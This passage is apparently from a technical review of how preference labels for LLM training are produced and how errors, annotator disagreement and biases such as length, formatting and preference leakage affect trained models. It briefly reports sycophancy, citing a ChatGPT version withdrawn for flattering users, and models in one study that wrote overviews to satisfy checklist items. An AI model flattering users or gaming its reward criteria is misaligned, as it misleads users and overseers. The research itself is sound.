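But a tie can also hide a real difference. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) rejected pointwise scoring for *TaP*, their method for generating preference data in Chinese, because it often gave similar responses identical scores. They had GPT-4 score two responses together on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then averaged the four scores over both orders of the responses. Their dataset has 261,874 pairs from 27,715 instructions with five responses each, which is about 94% of all possible pairs, so very few can have tied. Models trained on the data did better than models trained on other open Chinese datasets, but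 those datasets also had different instructions and responses, so the comparison provides little evidence about the scoring.

The best scoring method may depend on how capable the judge is. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how often judges agreed with the correct labels on RewardBench. GPT-4o reached 90.5% when it named the better of two responses and 88.0% with pointwise scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did best with pointwise scores, reaching 79.3%, compared with 76.8% when it scored two responses together and 74.2% when it named the better one. *AIR* used two open models from 2024, so its result favoring pointwise scoring may not hold for the stronger judges available now. *AIR* also did not test a prompt that asks only which response is better, since all its pairwise prompts ask for scores.

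Pointwise scoring seems safest when a developer has many candidate responses for each instruction, because losing the tied ones matters little. With only two responses per instruction, every tie removes that instruction from the dataset, so pairwise comparison by a strong judge becomes more attractive.

### Guidelines and explanations

*AIR* concludes that annotation should be simple, but its experiments support only part of this. They tested guidelines and explanations only with pairwise scoring. Compared with the plain pairwise prompt, guidelines changed the average by −0.2, +0.5 and 0.0 points in the three experiments, and explanations changed it by +0.3, +0.6 and −0.6. These results suggest that the additions did little for a pairwise judge, but they don't show how the additions would affect a pointwise judge, which is the case most relevant to a developer following *AIR*'s advice.

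Wang, Zhang and Choi found that, in 30 of 40 comparisons, judges that gave scores were more accurate when they didn't write an explanation. They suggest that explaining commits the judge to one line of reasoning, which narrows the range of scores it is likely to give. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, an explanation cut the average standard deviation of its scores from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1.

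Explanations did help smaller models pick the better of two responses. Without them, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, an open model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. But all these figures measure agreement with existing labels, and Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't train models on the judgements.

### Checklists

The poor result for fine-grained questions in *AIR* could be due to the particular questions used. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the judge, wrote them from the user's request without seeing any responses. The judge then had to answer every question about both responses at once and base its scores partly on the number of "yes" answers.

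*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes a more careful method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). Despite the name, it trains with DPO. It works as follows:

1. Four small Qwen models answer each instruction, with varying success.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads the instruction and these answers, and writes a checklist of the ways a response could fail. It gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.
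3. The model being trained writes two new responses.
4. The 72B model scores each response on each item from 0 to 100, sampling 25 scores and taking the mean. If a program can check the item, the program's result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's score.
5. The response with the higher weighted average becomes the chosen one. Only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item go into the dataset.

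For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", the two checklist items are whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). A response that scores 100 on the first item and 90 on the second gets an overall score of $(100 \times 100 + 75 \times 90)/175 = 95.7$.

The researchers also added one general requirement to every checklist, that the response should address the request directly and in a suitable tone. In early experiments without it, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, presumably because an overview could satisfy many of the checklist's items.

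The plain judge in the same study scored each response from 0 to 100 with a nearly identical prompt and the same 25 samples, but without a checklist. *AIR* does not compare pointwise scoring with and without detailed criteria, but this study comes close to doing so.

| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
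| Plain judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The IFEval column shows the mean of that benchmark's four scores, the InFoBench column shows the share of requirements met, and the FollowBench column shows how often a response meets every constraint. RLCF is the only method here that improved on the starting model on every benchmark, and it beat the plain judge by 3.4 to 8.0 points. Besides using a checklist, RLCF differs from the plain judge by using programs and selecting pairs by their gap on a single checklist item. Without the programs, it still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points more than the plain judge.

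In one of the paper's examples, a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the plain judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a string of garbled text in several languages. With a checklist, the same judge gave them 95.2 and 0.

The results seem to depend heavily on how the questions are written. The researchers also tried checklists that the 72B model wrote from the instruction alone, as in *AIR*. These did as well on InFoBench (84.3) but reached only 72.8 on FollowBench, and the trained model averaged 75.8 on IFEval, below the starting model. A checklist written this way may largely restate the instruction, whereas flawed answers show what tends to go wrong.

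The benefit also depends on what the developer wants to improve. RLCF did best on benchmarks that count how many requirements a response meets, which resemble its own scoring. On AlpacaEval, it gained less than a point and the Skywork reward model did much better. *AIR* found that fine-grained questions don't help, but it relies mostly on general conversation and reasoning, so checklists may still be worthwhile for constrained requests. However, they require a lot of compute, as scoring 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight H100 GPUs.

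### Turning the judge's output into a score

A judge model doesn't really produce one score. It produces a probability for each possible next token, including the digits 0 to 9, and a developer can turn these into a number in several ways. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so the same response always gets the same score. He and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. One samples five scores at temperature 1.0, where the judge picks each digit in proportion to its probability, and averages them:

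$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} S_i$$

The other weights each possible score by its probability:

$$S_{\text{prob}} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,P_k, \qquad P_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here $S_i$ is the score from sample $i$, $\ell_k$ is the judge's raw output (the logit) for digit $k$, and $P_k$ is the resulting probability.

Suppose the judge gives these probabilities for two responses, with zero for all other scores:

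| Response | 6 | 7 | 8 | Greedy score | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.8 |

With greedy decoding, the responses tie, so they don't form a pair. With probability weighting, A wins by 0.5. With five samples, the result depends on chance. For example, if the sampled scores are 7, 8, 7, 6, 7 for A and 7, 7, 8, 7, 7 for B, the averages are 7.0 and 7.2, so B wins. With these probabilities, B would win about 6% of the time.

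In *AIR*, scoring responses with the judge's greedy decoding gave the best trained model, 1.9 points ahead of averaging five samples and 1.4 ahead of probability weighting. He et al. attribute this to random noise in the samples and to quirks in how the judge splits text into tokens.

The result seems to contradict Wang, Zhang and Choi, who found that the probability-weighted mean was more accurate than the greedy score in 92 of 120 comparisons. But they gave a tie half a point, so greedy decoding lost half a point whenever it scored two responses equally. On RewardBench, greedy scores tied in 35% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 17% for GPT-4o. The mean picked the better response in 69% and 72% of those ties, respectively.

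A rough calculation from these figures suggests that almost all of the mean's advantage comes from the ties. On the remaining pairs, both methods are right about 84% to 85% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 91% with GPT-4o. The mean is therefore the better choice when every pair needs a decision, but someone building a dataset can discard the ties and avoid pairs whose labels would be wrong roughly 30% of the time.

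This may be why greedy decoding did better in *AIR*, although He and colleagues didn't test it. A simple test would use probability weighting but keep only pairs with a margin of at least 1. RLCF gives indirect support, since it averages samples and then discards most of the pairs with small differences. RLCF worked about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench with 3, 5, 10 or 25 samples per item, though using fewer than 25 made the gains on FollowBench less consistent. Reducing the samples from 25 to 5 cut the scoring time from 92 hours to 40.

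### Ratings and comparisons from people

Human annotators can rate each response separately or compare responses directly. HelpSteer2-Preference contains both kinds of judgment for the same responses. Its annotators saw an instruction with two responses, rated each on a five-point scale for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but could reject both responses as invalid. They also wrote a reason for their choice.

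At least three people judged most pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely, and excluded the 22% whose average rounded to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs.

Annotators' comparisons of two responses had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the responses' helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale misses some real preferences. The correlation may overstate how well separate ratings would predict comparisons, because the same people did the rating and the comparing, one after the other, with both responses in view.

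To see which format is more useful, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A model that learned to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. One that learned from comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5. That loss ignores how strong a preference is, so they also multiplied each pair's loss by its strength $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad m \in \{1, 2, 3\}$$

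Counting a "much better" pair three times as much as a "slightly better" one raised the score to 92.7, about the same as for ratings. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave 93.7, so each format seems to contain information that the other lacks.

Weighting the loss by strength of preference made no clear difference when a chat model was trained directly with DPO. The model scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard with the ordinary loss and 52.9 with the weighted loss, a difference well within the margin of error.

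Training on the annotators' written reasons didn't improve the model's score on RewardBench. A model trained to write a justification and then name the better response scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the better response. The dataset is small and the annotators wrote their reasons freely, so more structured reasons might work better.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also mention that treating the higher-rated response as the winner of a comparison worked relatively poorly in early experiments. Yet UltraFeedback and *AIR* make their pairs this way. The advice to score responses separately may therefore suit judge models better than people, who seem less swayed by presentation order. HelpSteer2's annotators chose the second response only 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, and some of that gap could reflect real differences in quality.

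### Comparing answers to different instructions

All these methods compare two responses to the same instruction. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked annotators which of two responses to different instructions answered its own instruction better. For example, a correct list in reply to a request for four fruits is better than advice to wear sunscreen in reply to a request for beach activities.

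This lets a developer get new comparisons from existing data without generating more responses, even if each instruction has only one response. It can also distinguish between two responses that both won or both lost their original comparisons.

People found it slightly harder to compare responses to different prompts than responses to the same prompt. On summaries of Reddit posts, two annotators agreed 69% of the time when both summaries were of the same post and 62% when they were of different posts. On general requests for help, they agreed 70.1% of the time when both responses were to the same request and 68.8% when they were to different requests. Most of the training labels came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which provided about 50,000 comparisons for $100, while 2,000 human comparisons cost $720.

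Ordinary DPO can't use such pairs. Its derivation relies on the constant $Z(x)$ being the same for both responses, and this is only true if they share an instruction. Bansal and colleagues therefore use the joint probability of an instruction and its response, in a method called joint preference optimisation (JPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w,y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w,y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l,y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l,y_l)}\right)\right]$$

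The chosen response $y_w$ answers instruction $x_w$, and the rejected response $y_l$ answers $x_l$. Since $\pi(x,y) = \pi(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, each term in the loss is the usual DPO log-ratio plus a correction for the probability the model assigns to the instruction. If the two instructions are identical, the corrections cancel and the loss is the same as DPO's.

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with JPO and DPO and measured how often its responses beat reference answers. JPO's win rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogue. JPO uses both a new kind of comparison and a new loss, so these gains don't show how much the comparisons alone contribute. Pointwise scores could supply similar comparisons without further annotation, since a 9 for one answer and a 4 for another already rank them. This works only if the judge is equally strict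 with easy and difficult requests.

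## What wrong and biased labels teach

Some labels will be wrong whichever scoring method a developer chooses. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a dataset based on UltraFeedback. The instruction asked for only the number of a topic category, from 1 to 14. The chosen response began with the correct number, 13, but then posed and answered a string of other classification problems, getting many of them wrong.

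A label that wrongly favors the longer response could be a one-off mistake, or it could reflect a preference for long answers, in which case similar mistakes will appear throughout the dataset. Other labels look wrong to one person and right to another because people want different things. Random errors, consistent bias and disagreement affect a trained model differently, although researchers often call all of them "noise".

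### Random errors

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer response A to response B, and that random mistakes flip a share $e$ of the labels. A label favouring A can come from an annotator who prefers A and records it correctly, or from one who prefers B and makes a mistake. The observed preference for A is therefore

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

If 90% of annotators prefer response A and mistakes flip 20% of the labels, the share of labels for A falls to $p' = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the mistakes reduce it from 2.20 to 1.05. A still gets the higher reward, but the difference is only about half as large.

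Label errors don't change which response is preferred as long as the error rate is below 50%, but they shrink strong preferences the most. With 20% errors, even a unanimous preference shows up in only 80% of the labels, which caps the log-odds at 1.39. Preferences of 90% and 99% have log-odds of 2.20 and 4.60 with perfect labels but 1.05 and 1.35 with 20% errors, so a terrible response no longer looks much worse than a mediocre one.

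More labels can make up for random errors. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are flipped at random, a developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to detect a nearly even preference with the same confidence. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are wrong.

In practice, most pairs have only one label, and a model may fit a wrong label instead of averaging it away. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks the opposite way to the label, and mislabelled pairs often fall into this group, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They flipped labels at random in HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-5 then compared the trained models' responses with those of the SFT model. These are the trained models' win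 rates:

| Starting model and dataset | DPO, no added flips | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | Corrected loss, no added flips | Corrected loss, 20% | Corrected loss, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 83.4 | 81.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 71.3 |

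Flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's performance by 5 to 9 points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 16 to 19. Every model still beat the SFT model, as the formula would suggest. The original labels also contain errors. If 20% were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would make 44% wrong, so the much larger drop at 40% is not surprising.

The corrected loss builds the error rate into DPO. With $\Delta$ for the implicit margin, it is

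$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(\Delta)+a}{\exp(\Delta)+1}, \qquad a = \frac{e}{1-e}$$

Setting $a = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. With a larger $a$, a pair has almost no effect on training once the model strongly contradicts its label. Nobody knows the true error rate, so Wang, Liu and colleagues tune $a$ and prove that overestimating the error rate does no harm. But the proof assumes that everyone would agree on the better response if nobody made mistakes. Where people disagree, a loss that allows for a 40% error rate would push the model towards certainty about a response that only 65% of people prefer.

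Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to label errors. IPO, a variant of DPO with no correction for flipped labels, reached 86.5 with Llama on the unaltered TL;DR data, about the same as the corrected loss.

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tests the formula more directly, though on a model that represents texts as vectors rather than a chat model. The model was trained on 750 examples to match texts by the preference they express instead of by topic. Its accuracy on the hardest examples was 80.0% with the original labels, 77.1% with 10% of them swapped, 48.6% with half swapped and 17.3% with 90% swapped. The untrained model scored 48.3%, so the model learned nothing when half the labels were swapped and learned the reverse when 90% were.

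Mistakes about the strength of a preference seem to matter less. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), small shifts in HelpSteer2's preference ratings left a reward model's RewardBench accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without them. Entirely random labels reduced it to 53.2%, close to chance.

Methods that correct for label errors can also hurt performance when few labels are wrong. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) found that its robust variants did slightly worse than the baseline on lightly corrupted UltraFeedback labels and overtook it only as the corruption increased.

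### When annotators disagree

Most public datasets have one label per pair, which hides disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets that had collected several per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs. They disagreed about which response was better in 39% of cases, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The figure for HelpSteer2 was 24%.

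The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted why people might have disagreed. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
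| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. An annotator could prefer either response without making a mistake. The label-flip formula best fits disagreements caused by errors in a response, since one annotator may miss an error that another spots. The samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes of disagreement, so the percentages are rough, but style clearly accounts for a lot of it.

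Developers often combine several annotations by majority vote. This reduces random errors, but a three-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous vote. If 60% of people prefer response A, the label favors A 60% of the time with one annotator, 65% with three, and 85% with 25. Adding annotators therefore makes a divided preference look more like a unanimous one.

Reward models can learn to score one response well above another even when annotators disagreed about which was better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and compared the scores it gave the two responses in each pair. The scores differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators had agreed on the better response and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on each person's rating separately did not solve the problem. A reward model that predicts a range of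 scores was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, raising the AUROC by 0.16, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, that people differ most over formatting. In Community Alignment, a dataset that identifies its annotators, annotators chose bulleted lists far more often than responses written in paragraphs, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A model trained on the pooled labels would learn to give those people lists too.

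### Why more data doesn't remove bias

A biased annotator makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Suppose that the annotator responds to the difference in quality between two responses, $\Delta q$, but also to the difference in their lengths, $\Delta \ell$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \Delta q + b\,\Delta\ell$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the bias. If two responses are equally good and $b\,\Delta\ell = 1$, the longer one wins 73% of the time. A developer with 100 such comparisons would estimate the longer response's win rate as 73%, with a standard error of about 4 points. With 10,000, the standard error would fall to 0.4 points, but the estimate would still be 73% instead of the unbiased 50%.

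Methods designed for random label errors can reduce accuracy when the errors are biased. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers flipped some HH-RLHF labels to favour shorter responses, then trained models on the data. When they flipped 20% or more, Dr.DPO, a method meant to resist label noise, ranked responses less accurately than ordinary DPO. A plausible reason is that such methods give less weight to pairs that don't fit the general pattern, but biased labels create a pattern of their own.

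### Length, formatting and agreement

A bias in the labels doesn't always carry over to the trained model. The labels in MultiPref favour longer responses and responses with markdown formatting about equally, with log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. Yet *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO made the model's responses 96 tokens longer, while any change in its use of markdown was within the variation between runs. Part of the preference for length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

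Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. R-DPO adds a length penalty to the DPO loss. At its published strength, it cut the answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with markdown from 0.62 under ordinary DPO to 0.70. Weaker penalties may do little. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a model went through several rounds of DPO on new responses. R-DPO shortened its final answers by about 6%, and subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened them by about 1%.

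The choice of annotator also affects the length of a model's answers. When Geng and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o instead of their rule of preferring the larger model's response, the trained model's answers became about 200 characters longer. They think the added length explains the model's low length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

Annotators may also reward a response for agreeing with the user or flattering them. There are hints of this in Community Alignment, where Movva and colleagues found that optimistic responses that left out criticism had a win rate 12 percentage points higher, after controlling for length. Reddit users, however, preferred critical responses. Movva and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that preference training can make models sycophantic or overconfident. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered and agreed with users too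 much (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, *Feedback Forensics*, 2025). The withdrawal alone does not show how much the preference labels contributed to this behavior.

### Preference leakage

Judge models can also favour a model that learned from them or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage in their paper of that name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 instructions, and used SFT to train a separate student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

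Li and colleagues measure how much two judges favour their own students. For each judge, they calculate the percentage by which the win rate it gives its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If a judge gives its student 60% and the other judge gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20% of that average. The leakage score is the mean excess for the two judges.

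With Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Larger Qwen students showed the same pattern. Leakage therefore depends on the judges, and GPT-4o and Llama may rate responses similarly.

These students imitated the large models' writing. Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to preference annotation, in which GPT-4o and Gemini only picked the better of two sampled responses and the students trained on those choices with DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%, perhaps because a judge passes on less of its style by choosing a response than by writing one. At a win rate of 50%, that is still 2.6 points, more than the gap between most of the judging prompts in *AIR*. The DPO test covered only one pair of judges, but it is a good reason not to use the same model to label the training pairs and judge the benchmark.

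The judges could recognise their own students no better than by guessing, so they weren't knowingly rewarding them. Style seems to be part of the explanation. When another model rewrote the SFT students' responses to remove their distinctive style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

### Finding out what a dataset rewards

A developer can look for these biases before training. Feedback Forensics, the toolkit that Findeis and colleagues built, uses a judge model to decide which response in each pair shows more of a given trait, such as confidence or formality. It then compares those decisions with the labels. The Feedback Forensics app defines the strength of a trait as

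$$\text{strength} = 2\,(\text{accuracy} - 0.5) \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the trait, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the preferred response has more of it. If a trait has a relevance of 50% and an accuracy of 70%, its strength is $(0.7 - 0.3) \times 0.5 = 0.2$. A negative strength means that the preferred response usually has less of the trait when the responses differ on it.

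In Chatbot Arena data from 2024, structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) had the highest strengths, ahead of factual correctness (0.11). MultiPref makes it possible to compare kinds of annotator on the same pairs:

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.15–0.16 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.21 |
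| More formal language | 0.10–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17 |

Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo follows simpler rules of thumb than people do, and that non-experts follow simpler ones than experts. Random errors by people at a rate $e$ would also lower these numbers, but by the same factor, $1-2e$, for every trait. Non-experts are almost level with GPT-4 Turbo on verbosity and well below it on formality, so random errors can't be the whole explanation. The numbers are only correlations, and a trait that nobody listed won't appear unless the developer uses the toolkit's option to generate new ones.

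Movva and colleagues' method learns which features predict the winning response, without needing a list of them in advance. It converts both responses into vectors that represent their meaning, subtracts one from the other, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder is a small network that describes each difference using a few of 32 learned features. A language model reads examples of each feature and describes it in words, and a regression then estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant. The features recover about 67% of the predictive signal that a fine-tuned reward model finds. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers because the method isn't suited to detecting factual mistakes.

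Researchers found that preference datasets often reward opposite things. For example, jokes make a response more likely to be preferred in Reddit data but less likely in HH-RLHF, so mixing the two gives a model contradictory lessons. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, often because voters chose a harmful answer over a proper refusal.

This helps to explain why safety fell sharply when Ivison and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena data. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena pairs, then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed the refusal pattern most strongly and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other scores barely changed. The instructions and responses were the same both times, so the labels must have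 caused much of the problem, at least for the reward model.

### Combining people and judge models

Judge models are cheap enough to label every pair, so a developer with a limited budget for human annotation has to decide which pairs people should label. In *RLTHF* (2025), a judge model labels all the pairs, a reward model learns from those labels, and the developer ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. At the bottom of the ranking, the scores strongly contradict the labels, so the developer reverses them without human review. Human annotators start with the pairs just above these, where the labels are doubtful but the scores don't contradict them strongly enough to justify reversing them automatically.

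This should work well for random errors by the judge. A consistent bias is a bigger problem because the reward model will learn it too. If the judge nearly always prefers long answers, its occasional correct label for a short one will look like a mistake, and the developer may reverse it. People should therefore check some pairs where a known bias could have decided the result, such as a long, heavily formatted response that beat a short one, even if the reward model is confident.

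Human judgement is probably also more useful on subjective requests. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and more on writing and programming. But it matters which people a developer asks. The MultiPref results support using experts to reduce the influence of length and formatting, and the harmful choices in Chatbot Arena came from human voters.

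## Which instructions are used

Even a perfect annotator can only choose between the responses that an instruction produces. If a request is too vague for any model to determine what the user meant, the label may reflect only which response happened to match the user's intent.

Instructions differ in at least four ways that could matter for training. Clarity is how well an instruction conveys what the user wants. Difficulty is how hard the instruction is to answer well once the model has understood it. Score variance is how widely scores vary across different responses to the same instruction. Coverage is the range of topics and tasks in the whole set of instructions.

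An instruction's difficulty and clarity can vary separately. "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" is clear, but a small model may get it wrong, while "Write something nice" is easy to answer but unclear. Researchers often judge an instruction by the scores of sampled responses, and a low score could mean that the request was hard, unclear or both.

### Selecting instructions by score variance

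The variance filter in *AIR* (He et al.) selects instructions by the variance of five responses' scores, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. *AIR* tests the filter by training on instructions with a variance of at most 1.5, between 1.5 and 3, or above 3.

For example, scores of 7, 8, 8, 7 and 8 have a mean of 7.6 and a variance of 0.24, which puts an instruction in the low-variance group. Scores of 9, 3, 7, 5 and 8 have a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 4.64, which puts an instruction in the high-variance group.

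The low-variance group produced the best model on every benchmark, leading by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct replaced Llama as the scorer, the low-variance group again came first on everything except Eurus. He et al. think that small differences in quality teach the model finer distinctions, whereas large differences often come from obvious errors or a vague request.

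In another filter, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated each instruction for clarity, specificity and coherence, and only those with top marks went into the dataset. The variance filter beat this by 2.2 points on average, so the responses seem to be a better guide to an instruction's usefulness than a judge's opinion of its wording.

Including earlier turns of a conversation in the instructions made little difference. It improved scores only on the second turn of MT-Bench, by 0.7 points. He et al. call this gain marginal, so the scale is presumably 100 points, and MT-Bench's 80 conversations are too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

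One weakness of the variance filter is that its results depend on which models answer. In *AIR*, responses from Phi-3-mini averaged 3.59, while the next-weakest model averaged 5.45 and most others averaged between 6 and 7. An instruction with four scores of 7 passes the filter if the fifth score is a 4 (variance 1.44) but fails if it is a 3 (variance 2.56). Some instructions may therefore have failed mainly because a weak model answered them.

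### How the variance filter limits margins

A variance limit of 1.5 excludes margins of 4 or more among the same five responses. To see why, let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. These two scores add least to the variance when the mean lies halfway between them, so that each is $R/2$ away from it. The other three scores can't reduce the total, so

$$v = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(s_i-\bar{s})^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{5}\cdot 2\left(\frac{R}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{R^2}{10}$$

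where $s_i$ are the scores, $\bar{s}$ is their mean and $v$ is their variance. A margin of 4 between any two responses means a variance of at least 1.6, which is over the limit of 1.5. Some people divide by four instead of five when they calculate a variance, but that only raises the minimum to 2.0.

There is also a maximum. The variance is largest when two scores are at one end and three at the other, which gives $0.24R^2$. With whole-number scores, these limits restrict the margins in each of the three groups:

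| Score variance | Possible gap between highest and lowest score |
|---|---|
| At most 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| Above 1.5, up to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Above 3 | 4 or more |

The average squared margin over the ten possible pairs is always 2.5 times the variance. It is 0.6 in the first example above and 11.6 in the second. Selecting instructions by variance is therefore the same as selecting them by the average squared margin of their pairs, as long as the pairs come from the same five responses.

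Some of the filter's benefit could therefore come from the smaller margins. He and colleagues applied the variance filter last in their combined experiment, after restricting the pairs to moderate margins, high-scoring chosen responses and a mix of on-policy and off-policy responses. The filter still raised the average from 44.61 to 45.68, so removing very large margins can't explain all of its benefit.

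But that 1.07-point gain comes from one training run, and nearly all of it is on benchmarks that a judge model scores. Arena-Hard rose by 2.1 points and WildBench by 1.2, while Eurus rose by 0.3 and LiveBench fell by 0.1.

### Evidence in favour of high variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, recommend the opposite of what *AIR* does. They sampled five responses per instruction from the model they were going to train, and scored them with a reward model. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each difference in reward into a preference probability and measured how far these probabilities were from 0.5:

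$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, and the sum covers every pair in both orders. This preference variance is 0 if all the responses are equally good and approaches its maximum of 0.25 if every pair has a clear winner.

The researchers trained on the half of the instructions with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. In each case, the highest-scoring response was the chosen one and the lowest-scoring was the rejected one. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

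| Starting model and instructions | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

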